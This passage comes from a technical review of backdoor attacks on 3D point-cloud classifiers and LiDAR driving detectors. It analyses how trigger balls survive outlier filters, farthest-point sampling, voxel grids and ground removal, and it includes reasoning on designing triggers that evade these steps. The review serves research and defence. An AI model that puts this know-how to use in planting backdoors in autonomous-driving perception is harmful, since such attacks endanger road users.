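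If the explanation holds, an engineer who does not know about the attack could be misled into turning the filter off. On ModelNet10, the engineer would see accuracy drop by almost nine points with the filter on. Turning it off would restore the accuracy but also let the backdoor work again.

An attack that keeps its labels correct, such as *Poisoning MorphNet for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack to Point Clouds*, should not produce this kind of drop. If a filter erases the ball from a real table, for example, a correctly labelled table remains. The filter did little to stop Li and colleagues' version of the attack, which succeeded 53.8% of the time without a filter and 51.9%, 49.7% and 41.1% of the time with k set to 2, 10 and 20.

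Checking the labels does not reliably remove poisoned examples either. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier on numerical descriptions of object shapes from a clean fifth of ModelNet10, then used it to discard examples with implausible labels. This removed up to 82% of the poisoned examples with false labels but only 14% of those with correct ones. It also discarded clean examples making up as much as 24% of the dataset.

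## Random sampling and farthest-point sampling

A ball trigger that remains after outlier filtering usually goes through a sampling step next. If the ball has more than a few points, random sampling almost always keeps some of them. Farthest-point sampling repeatedly keeps the point farthest from all points kept so far. It can reduce a dense ball to one point, but it will almost certainly not remove the ball entirely.

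### How much of a trigger random sampling leaves

If sampling keeps a share p of the cloud, it drops each trigger point with probability 1 − p. The chance that it drops all m points of a trigger is then very nearly

(1 − p)ᵐ

| Points in the trigger | Chance of losing all of them, half the cloud kept | Chance of losing all of them, a quarter kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 24% |
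| 10 | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| 32 | Less than one in a billion | 0.01% |

With half the cloud kept, a 32-point ball ends up with fewer than eight points in only about one input in a thousand.

The measurements fit this calculation. When Xiang and colleagues inserted between 5 and 40 points without an outlier filter, all three attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time at every number of points tested. With five points, the success rate fell by roughly the 3% the formula predicts.

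Such a small dip suggests that one surviving trigger point is often enough. Sampling leaves at most one of the five points in 19% of cases, so an attack that needed at least two should have lost about 19% of its successes. The PointBA result reported earlier also suggests that one point can be enough, since a single-point trigger worked about 97% of the time.

A defender could remove many more points. One version of PointNet++ lost less than 1% accuracy when Qi and colleagues cut its test clouds from 1,024 points to 256. But the table shows that keeping a quarter of the points still leaves at least one point of a ten-point ball about 94% of the time. To erase a 32-point ball in half of all inputs, the defender would have to keep only about 2% of the cloud.

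The training behind that tolerance may also help the attacker, though nobody seems to have tested this. For each training cloud, Qi and colleagues pick a dropout ratio at random between 0 and 95% and delete each point with that probability. On average, this would completely erase a 32-point ball from only about 0.6% of the training clouds. In the rest, the ball would appear at many different densities, and the network could learn to respond to a few of its points, just as it learns to recognise a chair from a few points.

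The ten-point ball that Gao and colleagues used still succeeded 100% of the time with random sampling in training. An outlier filter and small random rotations together cut its success rate to 11.7%, but adding random sampling unexpectedly raised the rate to 38.3%. Sampling thins the ball, which should make it easier for the filter to remove, so the ball itself probably doesn't explain the increase. Clean accuracy also fell, from 83.1% to 81.4%, so some of the extra "successes" may be ordinary errors caused by the false labels. Chance differences between training runs could also have contributed.

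### How farthest-point sampling chooses

The algorithm needs only a list with one distance for each point in the cloud:

1. Keep one point, usually a random one.
2. For every other point, record its distance to the kept point.
3. Keep the point with the largest recorded distance.
4. Measure every point's distance to the newly kept point, and replace the recorded distance wherever the new one is smaller.
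5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until enough points have been kept.

If P is the cloud and S the set of points kept so far, each new point is the p in P that maximises

min over s in S of ‖p − s‖

*RadiusFPS* (2026) describes farthest-point sampling as one of the most standard sampling methods for networks that read point clouds. On a well-known scan of a dragon statue, random sampling left some points bunched together and others far apart, while farthest-point sampling spaced them evenly.

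The even spacing follows from a covering property. Let r be the largest distance from any point in the cloud to its nearest kept point when the algorithm stops. This largest distance can only shrink as the algorithm runs, so each point was at least r from all earlier kept points when it was added, and no two kept points are closer together than r. The coverage is also close to optimal, since r is at most twice the smallest value that any choice of M points could achieve. To see this, take the M kept points and the farthest leftover point, which are all at least r apart. For any other choice of M points, two of these M + 1 points must share the same nearest chosen point, and at least one of the two is r/2 or more away from it.

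Farthest-point sampling therefore reduces a small ball to exactly one point, whether it had five points or 500, if the ball's diameter is less than r and the gap between it and the object is wider than r. The algorithm must keep at least one point of the ball, since otherwise the whole ball would be more than r from any kept point. It cannot keep two, because any two points in the ball are less than r apart.

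In a small example, an object has nine points on a line, at the integers from 0 to 8, and a trigger has four points on the same line, at 20.0, 20.1, 20.2 and 20.3. Farthest-point sampling keeps six of the 13 points, starting from 0.

| Step | Point kept | Its distance to the nearest point already kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Starting point |
| 2 | 20.3 | 20.3 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
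| 6 | 6 | 2 |

Farthest-point sampling keeps only one trigger point, which it picks second. The other three trigger points are within 0.3 of a kept point, while some object points are still 1 away from the nearest kept point, so the algorithm would keep all nine object points before keeping a second trigger point. Choosing six points at random would remove the whole trigger 5% of the time, leave one trigger point 29% of the time and leave two or more 66% of the time.

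Farthest-point sampling thins a trigger more than random sampling does when the trigger is denser than the object. Random sampling keeps points roughly in proportion to how many a cluster has, while farthest-point sampling keeps them roughly in proportion to the area the cluster covers. The example object used for the outlier filters has 2,048 points on four square units of surface, so if it is cut to 1,024 points, each kept point accounts for about 0.004 square units. The 32-point sphere that Xiang and colleagues set by hand at a radius of 0.04 then has room for about five points under farthest-point sampling, while random sampling would leave about 16. A 32-point sphere that matches the object's density has a radius of about 0.07 and room for about 16 points, so either method thins it by about half. These are estimates, not measurements, but they suggest that matching the object's density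 to get past an outlier filter also protects a trigger from the extra thinning caused by farthest-point sampling.

Researchers who work with noisy scans consider farthest-point sampling's tendency to select isolated points a flaw. *Topologically Relevant Landmark Selection on Point Clouds* (2026) notes that the method covers a point cloud better than random sampling but selects outliers. *Robust 3D Object Detection using Probabilistic Point Clouds from Single-Photon LiDARs* (2025) reports that it covers most surfaces and objects in good conditions but picks up a lot of noise in bad ones. Farthest-point sampling selects a stray point early, while random sampling that keeps half the points would drop it half the time.

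### Sampling before or after the outlier filter

The order of outlier removal and sampling can determine whether any points of a dense trigger reach the network. If statistical outlier removal runs first on the 13 points on the line, with k = 2 and an upper limit two standard deviations above the mean, it deletes nothing, because the trigger's points have neighbour distances of 0.10 to 0.15 and the limit is about 1.8. Farthest-point sampling then keeps one trigger point, which may be enough to activate the backdoor.

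When sampling runs first, the filter receives only the six sampled points. The object's points now have neighbour distances of 2 or 3, while the trigger's one remaining point has a neighbour distance of 13.3, above the new limit of about 12.4. The filter deletes that point, so no trigger reaches the network. Even k = 2 is enough to catch the trigger because sampling has left its cluster with fewer than k points.

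This argument is based on geometry, and no published experiment appears to compare the two orders on a backdoor trigger. Xiang and colleagues sampled before filtering, but they sampled at random, which preserves a cluster's density relative to the object. The reversed order should also fail against their density-matched spheres, which would keep about 16 points, and against a ball that touches the object.

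The usual advice is to filter outliers before sampling. *Robust Topological Feature Extraction for Mapping of Environments using Bio-Inspired Sensor Networks* (2014) deletes points whose neighbours are far away before running farthest-point sampling, which it calls maxmin, so that the sampling does not select outliers. This order makes sense for stray points from sensor noise, which are already isolated before sampling. A dense ball becomes isolated only after sampling, so an engineer worried about both would have to filter both before and after sampling.

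### Sampling inside the network

Some networks contain farthest-point sampling as a layer. A user cannot simply switch it off, because the later layers were trained on its output. It also affects a trigger differently from sampling done beforehand, because the points it does not select stay in the cloud.

PointNet++ uses farthest-point sampling to choose centres. Its basic classifier picks 512 centres from the input and gathers the points within a radius of 0.2 around each one, up to a fixed maximum. A small version of PointNet then summarises each group. The network repeats this with 128 of the 512 centres and a radius of 0.4, then combines the 128 resulting summaries into one.

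A trigger ball of radius 0.05 fits easily inside one of the first groups. If sampling keeps just one of the ball's points as a centre, that centre's group still includes the ball's other points, so the network receives the trigger at close to full density. If the ball is more than 0.2 from the object, the group contains only trigger points. Choosing 128 centres at random from 1,024 points would miss a ten-point ball 26% of the time, but farthest-point sampling will not miss it if the gap between the ball and the object is wide enough. The built-in layer should therefore help the attacker, if it has any effect.

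In practice, the effect is too small to see. Plain PointNet has no farthest-point sampling layer, and on ModelNet40 the attacks by Xiang and colleagues had average success rates of 94.0% to 96.0% against it, depending on the shape of the cluster. Against PointNet++, which has the layer, the averages were 93.7% to 96.9%. For the single-sphere triggers in *STONE*, the average success rates on the two networks differed by at most three percentage points on each of three datasets. Success rates this high leave little room for the layer to raise them, but they show that it doesn't protect the network.

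Driving detectors are different because a street scene is much larger than the objects in it. *PointRCNN*, an early detector of this kind, uses plain farthest-point sampling in all its grouping layers, according to *SASA* (2022). In *3DSSD*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2020) measured how this sampling affects small objects in nuScenes, a dataset of street scenes from Boston and Singapore. With 4,096 points kept, 99.7% of labelled objects still had at least one point. The share fell to 65.9% with 1,024 points and 51.8% with 512.

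This is consistent with the covering property. When 512 points cover an area of 70 by 80 metres, they are about three metres apart, and a pedestrian can stand between them. A ball in the pedestrian's hand is not isolated on that scale, because the ground and the pedestrian are both well within r of it. The guarantee that sampling keeps at least one point of a ball beside a single chair therefore fails in a street scene, where sampling could remove every point of the trigger. But these figures are for ordinary objects, and nobody seems to have counted trigger points in the same way.

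Designers of detectors have changed the sampling to avoid losing pedestrians. Yang and colleagues compare points by how much their network features differ as well as by the distance between them. Ground points have similar features, so the method keeps fewer of them. With 1,024 points, this raised the share of nuScenes objects that kept at least one point from 65.9% to 89.2%. Their detector, 3DSSD, chooses half its points this way and half by distance alone, which raised average precision for cars on KITTI from 70.4% to 79.4%.

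IA-SSD, a later detector described in *PDM-SSD* (2025), goes further and trains part of the network to predict which points belong to objects, then keeps those points. Both changes probably favour a trigger as well. A network that has learned to link a ball to the label "car" is likely to compute unusual features for the ball's points. If the attacker poisoned the training data, the part that selects points may also have learned to keep the ball. This is again an inference worth testing.

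3DSSD also samples before its first layer, choosing about 16,000 points at random from each KITTI scene. If the scene has 100,000 points, a 32-point ball keeps about five points on average and disappears in about 0.4% of cases. Parsons and Li, who used 3DSSD to design their trigger, copied the trigger's points partly to keep sampling from thinning it too much. Copies only millimetres apart should help a trigger survive random selection, but they should not make farthest-point sampling choose more of its points as centres.

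### Sampling methods that avoid outliers

The most direct study of this flaw in classifiers is *Enhancing Sampling Protocol for Point Cloud Classification Against Corruptions* (IJCAI 2025), by Li, Tang and colleagues. They argue that farthest-point sampling inherently selects outliers because it judges points only by distance. Their replacement scores each point's isolation as the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that lie beyond a typical neighbourhood radius. That radius is the median distance from a point in the cloud to its 20th nearest neighbour. When the model is in use, farthest-point sampling runs as before but cannot choose the 5% of points with the highest scores.

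The full method also varies the number of points and the choice of centres during training. It greatly reduced errors on clouds with added noise. For one network, PCT, the error rate fell from 40.3% to 7.5% with extra points scattered around the object, and from 42.9% to 7.5% with extra points in local groups. Part of this gain probably comes from the changes to training, since a different training method, which mixes pieces of different objects, reduced the same two error rates to 8.3% and 10.9%. But the 5% cut-off also mattered, because errors rose when the method skipped fewer points or many more.

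Li, Tang and colleagues tested their method only on corrupted clouds, not on backdoor triggers. Local groups of added points look something like a ball trigger, but the networks in these tests had not learned to associate such a group with a particular class. Low error on the benchmark is therefore weak evidence about whether a backdoor would still work.

The geometry suggests that the result depends on how many points the ball has. If it has more than 20 and is narrower than the typical radius, all 20 neighbours of each point are close by, so the points score zero for isolation and the sampling can choose them as before. In a ten-point ball 0.3 from the 1,024-point example object, 11 of each point's 20 neighbours would be on the object, beyond the typical radius of about 0.16. Each point would then score 55%, and the sampling would probably skip the whole ball.

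But skipping a point only stops it from becoming a centre. *Robust 3D Object Detection using Probabilistic Point Clouds from Single-Photon LiDARs* describes a similar remedy, which chooses centres only from points that are probably real but explicitly leaves the rest in the cloud for later steps. In PointNet++, a skipped ball would still enter a first-layer group if it were within 0.2 of a centre on the object. If it were 0.3 from the nearest centre, it would fall outside every first-layer group, and the network would not process the trigger.

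*CSI* (2023) chooses centres at random but gives points in dense areas a higher chance, on the grounds that dense areas tend to matter more, and excludes extreme outliers. This could backfire against a dense trigger, because a tightly packed ball would get more than its share of the centres, whereas ordinary farthest-point sampling might have given it only one.

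## Voxel grids and pillars in driving detectors

Driving software uses grids both to thin point clouds and to prepare them for a detector. Voxel downsampling thins a cloud by replacing the points in each cell with a single point. Voxelization prepares a cloud for the detector by sorting its points into cells, and it deletes points only when a cell or the whole grid is full. A small, dense trigger loses most of its points to voxel downsampling. Voxelization usually keeps almost all of them, but the network then merges the points in each cell into one set of features, which also loses detail.

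### Thinning a cloud with a grid

Voxel downsampling divides space into equal cubes and replaces the points in each occupied cube with a single point, usually at their average position. A ball trigger with a radius of 5 centimetres is no wider than a 10-centimetre cube, so it touches at most eight cubes and ends up with one to eight points, whether it started with 32 or 500. Downsampling cannot remove the ball entirely, because every occupied cube produces a point.

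Averaging can also blur a trigger, unlike random sampling and farthest-point sampling, which only keep or delete existing points. If a cube contains six points from a pedestrian's sleeve and two from a ball resting against it, averaging replaces them with one point, a quarter of the way from the center of the sleeve points to the center of the ball points. If the ball floats more than a cube's diagonal away from the pedestrian, the two share no cubes and the ball keeps its position.

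An outlier filter is more likely to remove the trigger ball after voxel downsampling than before it. With k = 20, a point in a ball of eight or fewer points has most of its 20 nearest neighbours outside the ball. There seem to be no published tests of voxel downsampling on a backdoor trigger, so these effects are calculated rather than measured.

### Cells as input to a detector

Voxelization leaves the points where they are. *End-to-End Multi-View Fusion for 3D Object Detection in LiDAR Point Clouds* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2019) calls the usual version hard voxelization. This version reserves memory for a maximum number of cells and a maximum number of points in each, assigns every point to the cell that contains it, and discards any points that exceed these limits.

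The limits differ between detectors and between versions of the same detector. *SECOND* (Yan, Mao and Li, 2018) divides the scene into voxels, whereas PointPillars uses pillars. For PointPillars, NVIDIA's documentation and OpenMMLab's *Learn about Configs*, a manual page for the MMDetection3D toolbox, set a much lower limit on points per pillar than the original paper did.

| Detector and source | Cell size in metres | Most points per cell | Most cells per scene |
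|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, Lang and colleagues | 0.16 × 0.16, full height | 100 | 12,000 |
| PointPillars, OpenMMLab | 0.16 × 0.16 × 4 | 32 | 16,000 in training, 40,000 in testing |
| PointPillars, NVIDIA | 0.16 × 0.16 × 4 | 32 | 16,000 in training, 10,000 in testing |
| SECOND, Yan and colleagues | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.4 | 35 for cars, 45 for pedestrians and cyclists | Set by the user |

The limit on cells rarely matters on KITTI. Lang and colleagues count 6,000 to 9,000 occupied pillars in a typical scene, and Yan and colleagues count 5,000 to 8,000 occupied voxels.

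The limit on points matters more, because a pillar collects points from the full height of an upright surface. KITTI's scanner measures points about 0.18 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically. A strip of a pedestrian's front 16 centimetres wide and 1.7 metres high should therefore return about 120 points at a distance of ten metres, 30 at 20 metres and seven or eight at 40 metres. With a limit of 32, pillars on pedestrians closer than about 20 metres can overflow even without a trigger.

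### Which points the limits remove

Lang and colleagues describe randomly choosing which surplus points to discard, but widely used code processes the points in order. In OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmdet3d.core.voxel.voxel_generator*, the code adds each point to its cell if there is room and skips it otherwise. If the point's cell does not exist yet, the code creates it unless the grid has reached its limit on cells. When space runs out, the code therefore keeps the points that came earlier in the list. The GPU version, OpenMMLab's *voxelization_cuda_kernel.cuh*, gets the same result in its default mode by counting how many earlier points share each point's cell.

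Yan and colleagues describe a rule that can discard more points. Their loop stops as soon as the number of cells reaches the limit, so it drops every later point, even one whose cell already exists and has room.

Shuffling the point list beforehand makes it random which points are dropped, and OpenMMLab recommends this in its code comments. The example settings from OpenMMLab and NVIDIA shuffle during training but not testing. A settings file for a newer detector, *dsvt voxel*, shuffles during both and lists no limits for its voxel step.

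Points at the end of the list are therefore at risk in testing, including those of Parsons and Li's trigger, which they append to a stored scene. If a pillar already has 32 points from a pedestrian, every trigger point in that pillar is dropped. If the grid has no cells left, every trigger point that would have opened a new one is dropped too. A real object on the street would not have this disadvantage, because the scanner would record its points along with those of its surroundings. Digital tests may therefore slightly understate how well a trigger survives these limits.

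Dynamic voxelization doesn't limit the number of cells or the points per cell, so it keeps every point inside the detector's range. Zhou, Sun and colleagues give an example with 13 points in four cells, which hold six, four, two and one. Hard voxelization with room for three cells of five points each must drop one cell. If it drops the second, it also loses one point from the fullest cell, so it keeps eight points and leaves seven of its 15 slots empty. Dynamic voxelization keeps all 13 points in 13 slots.

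Zhou, Sun and colleagues introduced this method to save memory and to keep detections from changing between runs because different points are randomly dropped. It also guarantees that every trigger point within range reaches the network. In OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmcv.ops.voxelize*, setting a limit to −1 turns it on. Open3D's function has limits, but they default to about nine quintillion, so in practice they never apply.

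### An upright plate in each grid

Consider a thin upright plate, 0.2 metres wide and 0.3 metres high, about the size of a sheet of A4 paper. It is parallel to one side of the grid and placed at random.

In PointPillars, the plate occupies two pillars three quarters of the time and three otherwise, regardless of its height. In SECOND, with the original paper's voxel size, it almost always spans two columns of voxels. It fits within one layer a quarter of the time and spans two otherwise, so it occupies two or four voxels, 3.5 on average. With finer voxels of 5 by 5 by 10 centimetres, it would usually span five columns and four layers, or 20 voxels, though at 20 metres the scanner would record only about seven points on it.

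Sorting points into any of these grids preserves the plate's shape. PointPillars gives each point nine values: its three coordinates, its intensity, its offset from the average position of the pillar's points, and its horizontal offset from the pillar's centre. A learned layer turns these into 64 features, and the network keeps only the largest value of each feature across the pillar.

Those 64 numbers summarise everything between the ground and the top of the scene. They can record that something lies at chest height, since height is one of the nine values, but they cannot preserve the plate's full outline. If the plate hangs from a rucksack, each number keeps only the largest value from the plate's and the pedestrian's points combined. SECOND compresses each voxel in a similar way, but its voxels are only 0.4 metres high, so it initially keeps the plate separate from the pedestrian's legs.

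According to *HVNet*, smaller voxels improve detection, especially of small objects, but take longer to process, while larger ones miss fine features and exact positions. This loss of detail should affect a trigger that depends on a precise shape. It matters less for one that depends on brightness, such as Chaturvedi and colleagues' reflective trigger, because a single bright point can determine a feature's largest value.

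### A trigger designed for driving detectors

Parsons and Li provide the most detailed results on a trigger that has to pass through a detector's grid. It is hard to calculate which small movements would improve such a trigger, because a point's cell stays the same until the point crosses a boundary, then changes abruptly. They therefore designed the trigger on 3DSSD, which reads points without a grid, and used it to attack other detectors. They trained 3DSSD on nuScenes and then on cars from KITTI.

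They started with 250 points spread evenly through the one-metre sphere and repeatedly adjusted the coordinates so that 3DSSD reported a car with more confidence and closer to the sphere, ideally with several candidate boxes around it. The calculation did not reward boxes with a car's dimensions, so the trigger did not have to look like a car.

Next, they took a working PointPillars detector and continued training it on data in which a few cars carried the trigger. They then tested the trigger on 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists. It succeeded on 63% of the pedestrians and 83% of the cyclists, or 73% overall. With a sphere of random points, the rates were 29% and 55%. The researchers have not yet built the object.

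Tests on PointPillars also covered 360 combinations of nine poisoning rates (0.1% to 15%), ten radii (0.1 to 2 metres) and four values for the number of copies per point. Attack success was low at radii up to 0.9 metres and jumped at one metre, where it peaked at 83%. It levelled off at poisoning rates of about 5% to 10%. Each main result comes from a single training run.

The share of pedestrians and cyclists that the detector failed to recognise, whether or not it reported a car instead, depended much less on the poisoning rate and exceeded 80% in most combinations. Since the lowest rate corresponds to three altered scenes, much of the disruption probably comes from the inserted points themselves rather than from a learned backdoor. Running an unpoisoned detector on scenes with the sphere added would show how much, but Parsons and Li do not report that test.

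Missing controls also make the loss of accuracy on clean scenes hard to interpret. Average precision fell by 7.7 points with the random sphere and by 6.1 with the optimised trigger. Parsons and Li attribute nearly all of this to the extra training, but both detectors had trained on altered scenes. A detector given the same extra training on clean scenes would be a fairer comparison.

At a poisoning rate of 2% and with the same number of points, a box-shaped trigger with a car's proportions succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 61% for the sphere. Parsons and Li suggest that the sphere works better because it looks the same from every direction and packs its points more tightly. Only the box's design process included a reward for car-like shapes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of shape.

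### Whether copying helps a trigger through the grid

Parsons and Li expand the trigger to 1,000 points with slightly shifted copies. They reason that more points should make it more likely that some remain when a detector thins the cloud, and that the shifts should let some copies reach neighbouring cells. Across the combinations they tested, the median success rate was 17% with half as many points as the original trigger, 28% with the original number, 30% with twice as many and 33% with four times as many.

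The first reason depends on whether the cells overflow. If 1,000 points are spread evenly through a sphere of radius one metre, there are about 239 per cubic metre. A pillar through the centre of the sphere cuts out a column two metres high, so it contains

239 × 0.16 × 0.16 × 2 ≈ 12 points

Pillars across the sphere's whole footprint average about eight trigger points each. Without copying, the central pillar would have about three. In SECOND's original grid, a voxel well inside the sphere would contain about four of the 1,000 points. All of these numbers are far below the limits. Because the copies sit in groups of four, some pillars hold more than the average, but only about one sphere in nine would have a pillar with more than 32 trigger points.

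In pillars that also contain part of a nearby pedestrian or car, copying should help during training, when the software shuffles the points. If a pillar has 60 points from a car and three from the trigger, keeping 32 at random loses all three trigger points 11% of the time. With 12 trigger points, the chance of losing them all is about 0.04%. In testing without shuffling, copying does nothing in this pillar, because the car's points come first and fill it. Only a few pillars near the middle of the sphere are likely to be this crowded, so the limits would remove a small part of the trigger with or without copying.

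The second reason, that the shifts carry copies into neighbouring cells, applies to very few copies. If the shifts have a standard deviation of one millimetre in each direction, about 1% of copies land in a different pillar from their originals. At five millimetres, 5% do. At one millimetre, seven or eight of the 750 extra points would change pillars, and most of those would land in pillars that already had trigger points. Copying would therefore add roughly one pillar to the 100 or so that the original 250 points occupy. With the same one-millimetre shifts, the chance of crossing a boundary is also about 1% in SECOND's original grid and 4% with voxels of 5 by 5 by 10 centimetres.

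Copies that stay in their original cell have little effect on the features. If a pillar contains only trigger points and each is copied four times, the average position and the largest value of every feature stay the same, apart from the tiny shifts. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmcv.ops.scatter_points* lets a detector combine the points in a cell by their maximum, mean or sum, and only the sum would change much. Hu (2022) notes in *Point Density Aware Voxels for LiDAR 3D Object Detection* that voxel-based detectors typically ignore how densely the points are packed.

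Copying trigger points can change how PointPillars encodes a pedestrian in the same pillar, because PointPillars measures each point's offset from the average position of all the points in the pillar. With eight pedestrian points and three trigger points, the trigger contributes 27% of that average. Copying the trigger points until there are 12 raises the trigger's share to 60%, which changes the offsets of the pedestrian's points too. This happens even if the pillar stays within its point limit and every copy stays inside the pillar.

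The measured success rates fit this account. If the lowest setting keeps half of the 250 points, the trigger occupies about 75 pillars instead of 100. Restoring the missing half raised the median success rate by 11 percentage points. Adding 750 copies, which fall in almost no new pillars, raised it by only five more. The pillar counts are for a one-metre sphere, while the medians cover all ten radii, so the comparison is rough. Some of the last five percentage points could also come from the design stage, where copies help the trigger survive 3DSSD's sampling.

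All these counts assume an even spread, which describes the random sphere better than the optimised one, because Parsons and Li let the points move outside the original sphere during design. But 1,000 points would fill every pillar they occupy to the limit of 32 only if they gathered in about 31 pillars, a quarter of the sphere's footprint. Counting the optimised points in each pillar would show whether they cluster that tightly.

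Limits on points per pillar could matter more for small spheres. A sphere with a radius of 0.1 metres touches about five pillars, so at most about 150 of its 1,000 points would be kept. This may partly explain the poor results at small radii, if those spheres also had 1,000 points. It does not explain the jump in results between 0.9 and one metre, where the average falls from ten points per pillar to eight.

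It is also unclear how a physical trigger could produce the copies. At ten metres, KITTI's scanner takes measurements about three centimetres apart horizontally, so a small reflector would probably return one point rather than four within a few millimetres. Beyond about 12 metres, fewer than 1,000 measurements would cross the sphere. Voxel downsampling would also undo most of the copying. With 10-centimetre cubes and one-millimetre shifts, it would reduce the 1,000 points to about 260.

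### Moving from pillars to voxels

Parsons and Li also attacked SECOND, with weaker results. They changed the trigger, increased the poisoning rate twentyfold and relaxed the definition of success, so the two detectors were not tested under the same conditions.

| | PointPillars | SECOND |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training scenes altered | 0.5% | 10% |
| Radius of the sphere | 1 metre | 1.25 metres |
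| Trigger points before and after copying | 250 and 1,000 | 300 and 1,500 |
| Greatest distance from trigger to reported car | 3 metres | 5 metres |
| Overlap required to count the original object as still detected | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Success with the optimised trigger | 73.0% | 47.5% |
| Success with a random sphere | 42.0% | 56.5% |

The success rates count every car that the detector reports with a confidence of at least 0.1. At this low threshold, random points did better than optimised ones on SECOND. When Parsons and Li counted only cars with a confidence of at least 0.5, the random sphere's success rate fell to 8.0% and the optimised trigger's to 25.5%, so optimisation did raise the detector's confidence in the false cars.

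Parsons and Li attribute the weaker result on SECOND to how it handles height. PointPillars merges each vertical column before it compares neighbouring columns, so a dense cluster produces a strong response through its footprint, however its points are arranged vertically. SECOND first applies 3D convolutions, learned filters that combine neighbouring voxels. In the version Yan and colleagues describe, the scene has ten vertically stacked layers of voxels, and the filters combine three layers at a time until two remain. A cluster that looks dense from above but has no car-like vertical structure may therefore produce a weaker response.

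The explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not test it directly. The attack's lower success rate on SECOND is more striking because the more generous scoring and higher poisoning rate should have favoured it there. However, the larger sphere may have lowered the success rate, since success on PointPillars declined slightly at radii above one metre. The random sphere results are also hard to reconcile with a simple version of the explanation, because that sphere has no car-like structure either, yet it produced more false cars on SECOND than on PointPillars, at least at low confidence.

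A direct test would use the same trigger, poisoning rate and scoring on PointPillars and SECOND, then shuffle the heights of the trigger points without moving them sideways. If Parsons and Li are right, the shuffling should have little effect on the attack on PointPillars and more on the attack on SECOND.

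## Ground removal, range limits and weather filters

A detector's grid keeps nearly every trigger point inside its range, but driving software can delete points before they reach the grid. Ground removal deletes the road surface, range limits delete everything outside a fixed box, and weather filters delete returns from snow and rain. No published experiment appears to test any of these steps against a backdoor trigger, so the conclusions below about which triggers survive are inferences from how the steps work and where researchers have placed their triggers.

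### How software removes the ground

*Patchwork++* (Lee, Lim and Myung, 2022) reports that about half the points in an outdoor scan lie on the ground. Deleting them halves the work for later steps. It also helps programs that find objects by grouping neighbouring points, because the road would otherwise connect separate objects.

The simplest way to remove the ground is with a height threshold. On KITTI's car the scanner sits 1.72 metres above the road, so the software can delete every point less than, say, 0.2 metres above the road under the car. This works only on flat roads. If the road ahead climbs by 2%, road points more than 10 metres away are above the threshold and stay in the cloud. If it falls by 2%, an object 40 metres away stands 0.8 metres lower, and the filter deletes its bottom metre.

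A single fitted plane can follow a tilted road, but not bumps, kerbs or changes of slope. The usual fitting algorithm, RANSAC, picks three points at random, counts how many others lie close to the plane through them, and repeats this many times. It keeps the plane with the most points close to it. Ground removal then deletes every point within a set distance of that plane.

Region-wise methods fit many small planes instead. Patchwork++ works in five steps:

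1. It deletes ghost points below the road, which come from laser pulses that bounced off a car or a window. These points are both very low and dim.
2. It divides the surroundings into bins, arranged in rings around the sensor.
3. In each bin it sets aside vertical surfaces such as walls, then fits a plane to the lowest remaining points.
4. It accepts the plane as ground if it is nearly level, low and flat. The limits for height and flatness adapt to the ground found in earlier scans.
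5. It compares rejected bins with the ground found elsewhere in the same scan and restores those that are flat enough.

Lee and colleagues tested these methods on SemanticKITTI, a version of KITTI with a label for every point. Patchwork++ found 98.2% of the ground points, and 94.9% of the points it classed as ground were ground. The figures for RANSAC were 94.0% and 89.9%. In a scene of 100,000 points, half of them ground, Patchwork++ would therefore also delete about 2,600 non-ground points. Most of these are probably close to the road, on tyres, feet and kerbs, but the averages don't show where they are.

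*GeLiFiSH* (2026) notes that Patchwork++ needs the sensor's height as input and was designed for dense 64-beam scanners. Patchwork++'s performance on KITTI may therefore not carry over to a car with a sparser sensor.

### Detectors that keep the ground

Many modern detectors, including PointPillars, SECOND and 3DSSD, do not remove the ground from the point cloud. In *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2022) describe the usual detector as three modules that convert the points to a compact form, extract features and produce boxes. None of them removes the ground. Parsons and Li train their stand-in detector on a second dataset partly so that it learns what the ground looks like.

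Autoware removes the ground on a separate branch from the neural detector, so a trigger standing on the road can reach the detector in full while the other branch deletes part of it. The ground-removal branch might still help against an attack that hides a car, because the trigger adds points and leaves the car's own points in place. A program that groups the points left after ground removal could still report an obstacle that the neural detector misses.

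### A sphere resting on the road

The effect of ground removal on a trigger depends on its size and on the height of the cut. Suppose points fill a sphere of radius R evenly, the sphere rests on a flat road, and the software deletes everything below height h. The share of points it deletes is

h² × (3R − h) / (4R³)

for any h up to 2R. With a cut at 0.2 metres, a sphere of radius one metre loses 0.04 × 2.8 / 4 = 2.8% of its points. A sphere of radius 0.2 metres loses exactly half, because the cut passes through its centre.

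Published thresholds for ground removal vary around this value. *GSeg3D* (Lodhi and Hertzberg, 2025) treats points within 0.125 metres of a fitted plane as ground. *GroundGrid* (2024) uses 0.3 metres in grid cells it classes as ground and 0.1 metres in cells with an obstacle.

| Height of the cut | Sphere of radius 1 m | Sphere of radius 0.4 m | Sphere of radius 0.2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.7% | 4% | 16% |
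| 0.125 m | 1.1% | 7% | 23% |
| 0.2 m | 2.8% | 16% | 50% |
| 0.3 m | 6.1% | 32% | 84% |

A solid ball would lose slightly more in some cases, because a scanner records only the side facing it. From far away, that side looks like a disc with evenly spaced points, so a cut at 0.2 metres removes 5% of the points on the largest ball, 20% on the middle one and, again, half on the smallest.

Parsons and Li's one-metre-radius sphere rests on the ground, so a cut at 0.2 metres would delete about 28 of its 1,000 points if they were spread evenly through its volume. That seems unlikely to stop the attack. They also show a design for a much smaller trigger, meant to make a cyclist disappear, with 30 chrome reflectors on a frame about 0.4 metres across. The same cut would remove about half the reflectors if the frame sat on the road, but it would remove none with the frame mounted on a bicycle's rear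 rack, as designed.

Zhang and colleagues provide the closest evidence on how a network responds to only part of a ball, because they changed the size of their trigger between training and use. A detector trained on balls of radius 0.4 metres missed 92% of the cars that carried such a ball, but only 69% when the ball had a radius of 0.3 metres. The smaller ball has 56% of the visible area, so it returns roughly 56% as many points. The attack therefore kept most of its effect after losing nearly half the trigger's points, although shrinking a ball is not the same as slicing off its base. If ground removal also ran during training, the network would learn the sliced version, and losing those points might matter even less.

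### Roof, rear window and road surface

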